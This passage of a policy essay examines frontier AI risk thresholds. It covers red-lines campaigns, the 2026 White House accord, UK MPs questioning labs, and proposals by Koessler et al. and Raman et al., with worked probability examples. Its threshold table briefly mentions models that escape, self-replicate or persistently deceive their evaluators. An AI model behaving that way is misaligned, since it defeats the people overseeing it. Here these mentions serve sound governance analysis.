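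The campaign's organisers proposed three steps before their deadline at the end of 2026. Governments could endorse initial red lines at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February, turning the companies' Seoul pledges into shared risk thresholds. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance could define a fuller set in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, a General Assembly resolution or a joint ministerial statement could open negotiations on a treaty. Even if every step had worked, governments would only have been about to start negotiating at the deadline, by which the campaign had asked for a working agreement.

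Progress has been slower than that. In its own record of progress, the Global Call for AI Red Lines lists a workshop in Delhi during the summit but no endorsement by governments. It also reports that the same six areas of risk, from CBRN weapons to children's safety, came up independently at all its workshops. In Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for worldwide controls on AI, but the next Dialogue is not until May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for red lines and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026).

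Two weeks later, on 21 September, 22 political leaders endorsed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", launched by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister. They asked UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the leaders did not define those thresholds. At least eight of them, including the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany and Kenya, came from countries whose ministers had planned at Seoul to identify such thresholds. The leaders of the United States, China and the United Kingdom did not endorse the call.

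The latest deadline came from Guterres, who urged member states on 23 November 2026 to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He was speaking at the close of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, whose call to action mainly concerned investment in AI capacity in the Global South. His target falls almost eleven months after the end-of-2026 red-lines deadline. As of December 2026, an enforceable agreement by that earlier deadline looks out of reach.

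### The White House accord

The American government took a different course. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six Seoul signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which also signed at Seoul, attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

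Each company agreed to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine set out.

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
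3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The accord contains no threshold. In the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies promise to "monitor" capabilities and to remediate "issues", but no capability or level of risk obliges them to stop. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with lax controls could pass if they work as designed. The accord also does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

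Still, outside auditors are a real addition to the Seoul commitments. An auditor could hold a company to the thresholds in its own safety framework, if the company agreed. The accord also says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but for now they are voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, broadly welcomed the accord. It argued that rules set in advance are often too prescriptive and harm innovation, and it liked that companies may choose their auditors without government licensing. It also thought the promises might have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could punish a company that broke its public commitments.

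Cato mainly complained that the accord does not make clear when, how and with what justification the government may intervene. Nobody has said who decides whether controls are "robust", whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, or whether the penalty would be a fine or an effective ban through export controls. Cato feared that this gives the executive wide latitude to punish companies with little need for justification. Cato did not ask for thresholds, but its complaint is a good argument for them. If a threshold were published, companies would know in advance what would lead the government to intervene, and could point to the threshold if it intervened without cause.

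### Withdrawing a model on official evidence

Two weeks later, on 13 October 2026, MPs on the British Parliament's business, innovation, science and trade committee asked a more practical question. They asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta what the companies would do if MI5, MI6, GCHQ or the AI Security Institute, as the British testing body is now called, warned them that a model was dangerous.

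Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said that his company would look into such a warning immediately. If OpenAI controlled the model, he said, it could halt training or deployment, or decide not to release the model. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic went further, saying that Anthropic would withdraw a model from the market if any of the agencies presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reported that both also said their companies may not be able to switch off models that other firms host on their own infrastructure.

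These answers go further than the Seoul commitments, but the companies did not say what evidence would convince them, and they would judge it themselves. The institute also needs access to a model before it can produce evidence, and it relies on companies to give that access voluntarily. De Zoete conceded that the institute cannot block the release of a model it considers dangerous. Cat Little, the senior official at the Cabinet Office, agreed that the whole system is currently voluntary.

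According to Infobae, Booth-Smith told the committee that voluntary commitments are not enough and rules should be mandatory. Duff Gordon wanted some mandatory elements, starting with incident reporting. When asked directly whether he supported a mandatory legal framework, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind said his company's priority was to work on standards. Rob Sherman of Meta pointed out that Britain already has regulators for particular sectors. All four companies signed the Seoul commitments, and two and a half years later they disagree on whether such commitments should become law.

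### Why there is still no shared threshold

The United States signed the Ministerial Statement at Seoul under President Biden, and politics has changed a good deal since then. In September 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a single set of global principles and standards for AI, and Donald Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". The same week, Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that his administration had asked the two companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Washington later reversed the request after British lobbying, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The two governments most involved in testing have already disagreed over access to models, and they will find it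 even harder to agree on when a model is too dangerous.

But politics only partly explains why the ministers missed their first target. Trump took office only 18 days before the Paris side event, and by then the OECD had spent months on a consultation without asking where the thresholds should lie. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call could also have proposed a threshold without American permission. They may have thought it pointless, since most leading developers are in the United States or China, but a concrete proposal would have given other governments something to accept or reject.

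Weak science better explains the early failure. The surveyed experts agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, that existing capability tests are limited, and that nobody knows which safeguards are adequate. A government that announced a maximum probability of catastrophe in 2025 could not have reliably determined whether a model exceeded it. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* argued before Paris that governments should still adopt reasonable, if imperfect, interim thresholds and update them as knowledge improves. This argument is persuasive for capability thresholds. Several companies had written them with the same immature science, and the European Union had already put a compute threshold into law. The science in 2025 was too weak to support a precise number, but the ministers could still have agreed on a rough description of how much help with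 a weapon is too much.

The worry about innovation is also reasonable, because a threshold in the wrong place would hold back useful models and an outdated one would waste time. But much of Cato's objection is to governments prescribing methods and licensing auditors. A threshold specifies a result and can leave the method to the company. Governments can also revise it. The surveyed experts strongly agreed that thresholds should be "future-proof" (1.47), which the researchers took to mean frequently updated. The company that wants to release a model should not be the one to revise the threshold, because it could raise the limit after seeing the model's results, as Birch could.

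Another explanation, which probably matters as much as the others, is that the ministers made nobody responsible for setting a threshold. Paragraph W3 names no lead country, no secretariat and no body with the power to settle on a text. The OECD collected opinions and the institutes tested models, which was useful, but neither had instructions to produce a threshold. The experts preferred a panel of governments, companies, academics and affected people, and the Seoul statement did not create one. The UN institution that 22 leaders proposed in September 2026 might do that work, but governments would first have to agree to set it up.

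## A proposal to state thresholds as probabilities of harm

Neither Seoul text included a numerical risk threshold. In June 2024, a month after the summit, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a way to set one. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, they argued that a company or regulator should first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities are too dangerous.

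Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had defined their thresholds directly in terms of capabilities. Koessler and colleagues noticed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid little attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold stricter than it needs to be, because would-be attackers may have no access to the model, or society may have improved its defences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly criticised OpenAI's framework in December 2025. OpenAI tracks a capability only if there is a plausible path from it to severe harm, but gives little detail on how it determines the probability or the severity.

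The proposal has three steps.

1. Define risk thresholds.
2. Use them to help set capability thresholds.
3. Rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

To translate a risk threshold into a capability threshold, a developer needs a threat model, which Koessler and colleagues call a risk model. For each pathway to harm, the developer works out the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down. Nobody can map every pathway for a general-purpose technology, so the researchers suggest starting with a few important scenarios.

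The three researchers want final decisions to depend on capabilities because these are easier to measure than risk. Risk thresholds would inform the decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve. A company might calculate that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and still keep it, because the capability is very valuable or because it has good reason to distrust the calculation. This acknowledges the state of the science, but it leaves the company much of the discretion that a limit should remove. The researchers also suggest what looks like a better compromise, in which an estimate above the limit could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the decision.

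### What the limit has to cover

A limit of 1 in 10,000 means little until someone specifies what is being counted. Koessler and colleagues found no good general guidance on how to specify this, so they looked at how regulators had done it in aviation, nuclear power, shipping, space launches and hazardous materials transport.

A 12-month period would fit a company's business cycle, but a group may need several years to develop a biological weapon, and an attack in the fourth year would fall outside the limit. A geographic limit is also awkward to set. The American nuclear safety goals of 1983 cover individuals within one mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles, whereas a model on the internet can contribute to a death anywhere.

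The limit also needs a rule for deciding which harms the model caused. At a minimum, the harm must be one that would not have happened without the model, but this test alone would include very many cases. One option is to count only direct effects, which would include an attack by someone using the model but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

The total risk allowed also depends on whether a limit applies to each scenario separately or to all of them together. American launch regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total. An AI company that applied one limit separately to biological, chemical and cyber attacks would likewise be accepting three times the stated risk. Risk also adds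 up across companies, so if each of the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments added 1 in 10,000 a year, together they would add about 1 in 500 a year.

For dangers that exist without AI, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds, in absolute terms. A relative limit would treat a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks the same as a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, though the first is far worse. The researchers leave open whether the baseline should include rival models, but warn against including models that competitors have yet to release, because each company could then justify its own recklessness by predicting that others will be reckless.

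### Limits in other industries

Regulators elsewhere put numbers on acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues collected these examples from official documents and a survey by Sandia National Laboratories in the United States.

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, United States | Failure that would prevent safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| Nuclear power, United Kingdom | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
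| Nuclear power, Netherlands | Accident killing 1,000 people | 1 in 1 billion a year |
| Transport of dangerous substances, United Kingdom | Accident killing 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in 1 million |
| Fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland | Accident killing 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 1 billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The Dutch figure comes from a formula. The yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 people may be at most 1 in 100,000, and this limit falls by a factor of 100 each time the death toll rises tenfold. Dutch regulators thus treat one accident with 1,000 deaths as much worse than a hundred accidents with 10 deaths each.

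Regulators that set two risk thresholds often require operators whose risk falls between them to keep it "as low as reasonably practicable". The operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI regulator could do the same, although critics of the principle find it vague and think it stifles innovation.

Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Doing the same for AI would give little guidance, because existing limits vary so much. The Swiss limits for events that kill 1,000 people are 100,000 times stricter than the British ones. Unusually, the maritime industry did a systematic cost-benefit analysis, using a ratio of benefit to risk from aviation and measuring benefits by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, since it may not reflect fundamental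 scientific advances, for example.

The comparison is weakest where there is no record of accidents. The aviation limit amounts to one catastrophic failure in 114,155 aircraft-years (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). This can be checked, because a fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would log the equivalent billion flight-hours in about 27 years. Engineers can also test the parts separately and combine their failure rates.

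There are almost no AI-assisted biological attacks from which to estimate a probability. The absence of attacks sets only a loose upper bound on the risk. Thirty years without an attack would show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly probability was below about 10%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take roughly 30,000 years without an attack, and the models and attackers would have to stay the same throughout. But attackers do change, and unlike worn engine parts, they look for weak points in a defence.

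### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may raise the annual probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people by at most 1 in 10,000. This limit is lenient, since the same probability is unacceptable under the British rule on transporting dangerous substances.

Suppose also that 20 groups are capable of attempting such an attack and that each has a 1% chance of trying in a given year. An attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time without the model and 0.2% of the time with it. The added risk is

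20 × 1% × (0.2% − 0.1%) = 0.02%, or 2 in 10,000 a year.

This is twice the limit, so the model fails. With 5 groups instead of 20, the added risk is 0.5 in 10,000 and the same model passes. The cutoff is 10 groups, but the regulator cannot find out how many groups there are by testing the model.

If there are 20 groups, the regulator can work backwards from the risk limit to a capability threshold. With a 1% chance each of making an attempt in a given year, the groups make 0.2 attempts a year on average. To add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the annual risk, the model may raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points (0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0005), from 0.1% to 0.15%.

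Nobody could test this directly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.15%, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 78,000 people with the model and another 78,000 without it. Even if a company could recruit that many people, it could not ask them to build a weapon.

Testers could instead break the attack into stages. Say there are five, and a group that reaches a stage has a 25% chance of getting through it. The chance of completing all five is 25% to the fifth power, or about 0.1%. If the model helps with only one stage, the limit allows the chance of success at that stage to rise from 25% to 37.5%, and a trial with about 210 people per arm could detect that increase. This is far fewer people than a trial of the whole attack would need, but the method depends on the model not helping at any other stage. A model that raised the chance of success at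 every stage from 25% to just over 27% would also reach the limit, and trials of that size would usually miss it.

The model might also affect how often groups try. If the prospect of easy advice doubled the number of attempts, the added risk would be 2 in 10,000 even if the advice were useless in the laboratory. A threshold for the success rate would not reflect this added risk.

### Arguments for and against

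The main argument for risk thresholds is that they directly limit the risk of harm, which is what people care about. A test score of 50 in virology and a test score of 50 in hacking may correspond to very different dangers, and a company that sets both thresholds at 50 could be spending its safety budget in the wrong place. Estimating both dangers in expected deaths or dollars would let the company compare them. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could get this benefit from risk estimates without setting a limit. A limit also obliges the company to act on the estimates, and because the company or a regulator sets it in advance, it is harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. It also leaves the choice of safeguards to the company.

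The main argument against stating thresholds as probabilities is that the estimates are so poor. There are few past incidents to learn from, researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail, and some pathways to harm may not have occurred to anyone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still described risk modelling for frontier AI as nascent compared with that in other safety-critical sectors.

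A limit gives a company a reason to prefer low estimates, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge. In the worked example, a company that wanted to release its model could get under the limit by assuming 5 groups instead of 20, and few outsiders could prove that assumption wrong. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate different stages of the attack. Another is for the regulator to check the estimates or produce its own.

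Some critics compare AI to electricity, which has so many uses that its makers cannot foresee or be held responsible for all the consequences. This objection supports restricting which harms count, as courts do when deciding who is liable for an injury, rather than having no limit. The argument for a limit is strongest where a single event could cause large-scale harm and the developer supplies the user directly.

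Setting a limit also means deciding how many deaths are acceptable and how much to value future generations. People will disagree about this, and many will find the question distasteful. But a company already accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, and stating how much at least allows other people to object.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Cybercrime is the easiest place to start because it is so common. Murray, Barrett and their colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, developed a six-step method that multiplies much the same factors as the worked example: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the probability of success and the damage. Experts estimate each factor without AI and then with it, using a model's test scores as a guide. They give ranges instead of single figures, and a computer draws thousands of combinations from those ranges to estimate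 how likely different amounts of damage are.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of them. Nine human experts assessed only one of the scenarios, and they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. This is a problem for risk thresholds, because the number of groups decided the result of the worked example. The researchers advised against using their exact numbers for decisions.

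In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) also estimated how much cybercrime damage a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would cause if anyone could use it through a public interface. They calculated that such a model would add $67.9 billion a year to global cybercrime damage of about $500 billion. They call the inputs illustrative, and the $500 billion figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

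Still, a very rough estimate can settle a decision if it is far enough from the limit. Anterola and colleagues used a reference point of $1 billion a year, a figure taken from a Californian law that applies it to single incidents. About $50 billion of their estimate comes from phishing, email fraud and simple malware, where defenders also benefit from AI. If better defences cancelled all of that, about $18 billion would remain. To bring the full estimate below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut the model's effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. An audit would have to establish whether any company's safeguards do this.

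The capability threshold they proposed is much simpler. A model should trigger stronger safeguards once it can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. They state that this threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed, because no model before 2026 had completed the attack. The risk estimate helped explain why such a threshold matters but did not determine where to set it. Even in the field with the best data, then, translating risk estimates into capability thresholds remains mostly a matter of judgement.

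Anterola and colleagues could not derive a limit for biology because sophisticated attacks are so rare that the number of attempts, the success rate and the death toll are all hypothetical. In addition, no existing test is at once hard enough, widely validated and broad enough to cover the whole path to an attack.

The alternative is to ask people for their best guess. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong records. They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists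 on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The second estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also prevented jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

An increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is 1.2 percentage points, which is 120 times the limit in the worked example, for an event a hundred times as deadly. Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. A company that had a risk threshold and gave the forecast some weight would have had to act at once.

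But it is hard to have much faith in it. When the institute later surveyed 77 forecasters for a study of a laboratory trial, their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though AI had by then passed the virology test. This was a different group answering a slightly different question, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. After the participants saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, the median fell to 0.2% and the range narrowed considerably.

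Parry and colleagues also asked people how the results of future trials would change their forecasts, which is close to the translation that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung had in mind. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI completed the laboratory tasks, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. If a regulator would accept a risk 0.1 percentage points above the first forecast, the highest acceptable success rate would be about 10%, assuming a straight line between the first two forecasts. A trial could distinguish that from 5% with around 430 people per arm. The 2025 trial had 153 participants in total, so this would be ambitious but not unreasonable. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* attempts a similar conversion from test results to risk, using historical cases and comparable events as well as expert opinion.

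### Who should set the limit

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should set risk thresholds, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. A regulator has a better incentive to take that harm seriously and more legitimacy to weigh it against the benefits. Until regulators set thresholds, Koessler and colleagues would rather have companies set their own than have none, and they encouraged companies to start experimenting immediately.

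Other experts also doubt that companies should decide alone. In a 2024 survey by Risto Uuk and colleagues, between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk, according to the Berkeley report *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). Almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately after a breach. But a third party need not be a government, and the experts surveyed after the OECD consultation preferred mixed panels.

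Neither companies nor regulators have enough information to do the whole calculation. Companies know more about what their models can do and how people use them, and a regulator would need a lot of expertise to check their estimates. But governments have intelligence on how many malicious groups exist, what they are capable of and what they want. In the worked example, a company could at least try to measure how much its model improves an attacker's chances, but it would have to guess whether there were 5 groups or 20, and a wrong guess would reverse the result.

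A regulator could set the limit, estimate the number of attempts and give companies only the resulting capability threshold, which would reveal little about any particular group. Each company would then have to show that its model stays below the threshold or that its safeguards compensate for the excess capability. It could do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The regulator would need the power to demand that evidence and enough staff to challenge it, since the company would still have a reason to make the risk look small.

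It is less clear which regulator should set the limit. Raman and colleagues point out that damage a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poorer one. A limit set in Washington or London would apply to models people use all over the world, and most of the people at risk would have had no say in it.

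## A proposal for thresholds in eight areas of risk

Raman and colleagues wrote their report in response to the Seoul pledges. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. Koessler and colleagues had explained how to derive a threshold from a limit on risk, but left others to set the limit. Raman and colleagues proposed thresholds in eight areas, with rules for applying them.

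A first draft appeared in November 2024, after a round table in Berkeley, and was revised after an online workshop in December. The draft covered only capabilities that someone might misuse. The final version defines intolerable risks much more broadly, as risks of severe harm to public safety, human rights, equality or the economy, or of "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The harm may come from deliberate misuse, a malfunction or an unintended chain of events. It may also build up from many small harms.

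The researchers wanted "good, not perfect" thresholds. Evidence about severe risks is scarce, and a government that waits for reliable estimates may get them only after a disaster. The researchers would therefore rather set thresholds that turn out to be too low than wait too long to set them.

The proposal is less clear about what should happen at a threshold. Raman and colleagues call intolerable risks "absolute" and say no benefit could justify accepting them. But they also write that some of their thresholds should lead only to more risk management, not a halt. The two statements are compatible if those thresholds are set below the point where the risk becomes intolerable. Still, a company would want to know which thresholds require a halt, and the list doesn't mark them.

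### What a developer could test

The table shortens the proposed thresholds. The last column is a judgement about whether a developer could check each one before releasing a model.

| Area | A model crosses the threshold if it | Testable before release? |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | is substantially more useful than the internet, scientific literature and manuals for planning or carrying out an attack | Partly, in trials with and without the model |
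| Cyber operations | can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, lets attackers outpace defenders, or exposes new targets | Partly, but defences also matter |
| Autonomy | can copy itself or escape, do research critical to improving AI, substantially speed up sensitive research, or help develop lethal autonomous weapons | Mostly |
| Persuasion | makes fraud more effective than existing techniques, or produces misinformation that causes immediate severe harm | Fraud partly, harm no |
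| Deception | can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators | Only indirectly |
| Toxicity | produces illegal content on request, or has outputs strongly linked to large-scale violence or human rights abuses | Illegal content yes, violence no |
| Discrimination | exceeds industry limits on bias and produces substantially unequal outcomes | Yes, for a particular use |
| Socioeconomic disruption | can displace a substantial number of jobs without adequate support, leaving large groups destitute | No |

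Self-replication is among the easiest risks to test for. Engineers can put a model in an isolated network and see whether it copies itself to another machine. But the proposal places the threshold several steps earlier and doesn't specify the steps. Illegal content is also easy to test for, but without a permitted failure rate, one bad answer in a million would cross the threshold, and every capable model would probably fail.

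For discrimination, Raman and colleagues suggest comparing outcomes between groups. A ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 usually indicates little disparity. If a bank's model approves 60% of loan applicants from one group and 45% from another, the ratio is 0.75. This is a problem for the bank but not necessarily for the developer, because the same model could give equal results at another bank. Raman and colleagues also want testers to check combinations of characteristics, since a model that treats women and an ethnic minority fairly on average may still treat women from that minority unfairly.

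The threshold for jobs depends on what governments do. The same model could be tolerable in a country with a basic income and intolerable in a country without one, and nobody would know until people had lost their livelihoods. A threshold is supposed to prevent the harm, and this one would not. The parts about violence and misinformation have the same flaw.

"Substantial" or "substantially" appears in five of the eight areas. The researchers define it as "something greater than detectable", but how small a rise a trial can detect depends on its size. If half of the participants succeed at a task without a model, a trial with about 390 people per group will usually detect a rise of ten percentage points, and one with about 4,400 per group will usually detect a rise of three. On this definition alone, a developer could cross the threshold just by running a larger trial.

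Raman and colleagues warn against treating every statistically significant result as intolerable, because a company would then have a reason to run insensitive tests. They recommend that a small increase prompt further testing instead. Their weapons case study sets a "substantial" increase at 25 percentage points, but they give no comparable figure for the speed of research or the number of jobs. They intended regulators and companies to fill in such gaps, and some of their sample thresholds contain the placeholders "x%" and "y%". The proposal is a useful template, but two companies could adopt the same wording and still set very different thresholds.

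### Acting before the danger point

The report's main rule is to leave a margin of safety by acting when the increase in risk is substantial, before it becomes severe. Anthropic had set a "red line" for weapons at the point where a model raises a non-expert to the level of a human expert. Raman and colleagues suggest stopping about halfway to that point, especially for models whose weights the developer plans to publish. Anthropic had also described its red line as a "substantial lowering of barriers", so "substantial" has been used for both levels.

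Suppose novices score 20 on a laboratory test and experts score 80, so the halfway threshold is 50. If testers underestimate a model's effect by 20 points, a model that raises novices to 49 in testing could really raise them to 69, which is worrying but still below expert level. With a threshold of 80, the same mistake could let through a model that raises novices well above expert level.

The margin also has to cover changes after testing, because users may fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), give it new tools or combine it with other models. A model with detailed knowledge of pathogens becomes more dangerous when combined with one that is good at planning. The researchers would also set the threshold earlier for CBRN weapons than for cyberattacks, because software patches are usually cheaper and quicker than physical defences against a pathogen.

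Other developers have adopted similar ideas. xAI's framework now includes a "margin of security" in its criteria for accepting risk, according to *Silent Revision* (2026). The Shanghai AI Laboratory uses "yellow lines" as early warnings. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) reported that no model it tested had crossed the yellow lines for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research.

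A wide margin holds back some harmless models. This is easier to justify when the risk is a pandemic than when it is a biased loan model, because the bank can correct the mistake.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Raman and colleagues also recommend setting some thresholds without regard to a model's safeguards, because users can bypass or remove almost all of them. They therefore want testers to use a version that needs no jailbreaking, and to add any tools or training an attacker could foreseeably add.

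This is much stricter than the Seoul commitments. The imaginary companies Alder and Birch, whose models both scored above their threshold, would have to stop no matter how well their filters worked.

The rule to ignore safeguards is right for a model with published weights, since the developer can neither monitor its use nor withdraw it, but it seems too strict for a model that runs only on the company's servers. Filters that stop 190 of 200 attacks reduce the risk, and the company can improve them or close suspicious accounts. If these measures didn't count, companies would also have less reason to build them. The researchers limit the rule to "some" thresholds and to the safeguards of early 2025, but don't specify which thresholds.

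### Whether the average or the upper end must pass

A trial's estimate of uplift is uncertain. Raman and colleagues say developers can check whether the mean uplift is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of the confidence interval is. Raman and colleagues want a larger trial if the interval overlaps the threshold.

Whether a model passes can depend on whether the threshold is compared with the mean estimate of uplift or with the upper end of its confidence interval. Suppose the threshold is an uplift of 25 percentage points, and 50 people attempt a task with the model and 50 without it. If 20 succeed with the model and 10 without it, success rises from 20% to 40%, an estimated uplift of 20 points with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 38 points. The mean is below the threshold, so the model passes on that measure, but it fails if the upper end is used.

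A larger trial with the same success rates would need about 615 people per group to bring the upper end below 25. That is expensive, but the company would be paying to remove its own uncertainty. Under the rule based on the mean, a company that has a favourable result from the small trial gains nothing by running the larger one.

The two rules also lead to different errors. If a model's true uplift is exactly 25 points, it will pass about half of all trials under the mean rule but only about one in 40 under the upper-end rule. But with 50 people per group, a model with a true uplift of only ten points would fail the upper-end rule more than half the time. For severe risks the upper end is the better choice, and it fits the researchers' wish to err on the side of safety. They should have recommended it outright and required companies to hold a model back while a larger trial is under way.

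### The baseline problem

Uplift also depends on what the comparison group in the trial may use. Raman and colleagues prefer comparisons with the internet, textbooks and other non-AI sources. They accept that comparing a new model with existing ones can be informative, but warn that relying on that comparison alone is a slippery slope, particularly for open-weight models, which can't be recalled once released.

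Small increases in risk compound when each model is compared only with the one before it. Suppose a company may release a model if it adds no more than 10% to the previous model's risk. The risk can reach 1.1^5, or about 1.6 times the starting level, after five releases, and 1.1^10, or about 2.6 times, after ten. A yearly chance of disaster of 1 in 10,000 would then have grown to about 1 in 3,900, although no single release looked alarming. If the 10% limit were measured from the original level, the company could not make the second release, because it would raise the risk to 1.21 times that level.

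*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Its review of company policies found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but on the principle that a new system must introduce no more risk than the state of the art. If no increase is permitted, risk does not accumulate over successive releases.

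A respectable argument for the post-AI baseline is that one company's stricter safeguards may protect nobody if a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that fixed standards could handicap development if other developers proceed with weaker safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that in October 2025 at least six of the 13 organisations with published frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to their competitors' models.

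Williams and colleagues think the argument holds only under conditions that often aren't met. For misuse, attackers would have to know about the rival's dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The argument doesn't hold for accidents, because the number of people who receive bad medical advice, for example, grows with the number of users. It also doesn't hold for loss of control, because if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second with the same chance roughly doubles the risk.

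A company also has to establish that its rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. That is difficult when developers are unsure how capable their own models are. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025 without having determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them.

To limit the damage, OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards in response to a rival only if it has rigorously confirmed the rival's lapse and judges that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. The company must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but the least careful developer still determines how far everyone else may relax theirs. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures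 because a competitor has killed more passengers.

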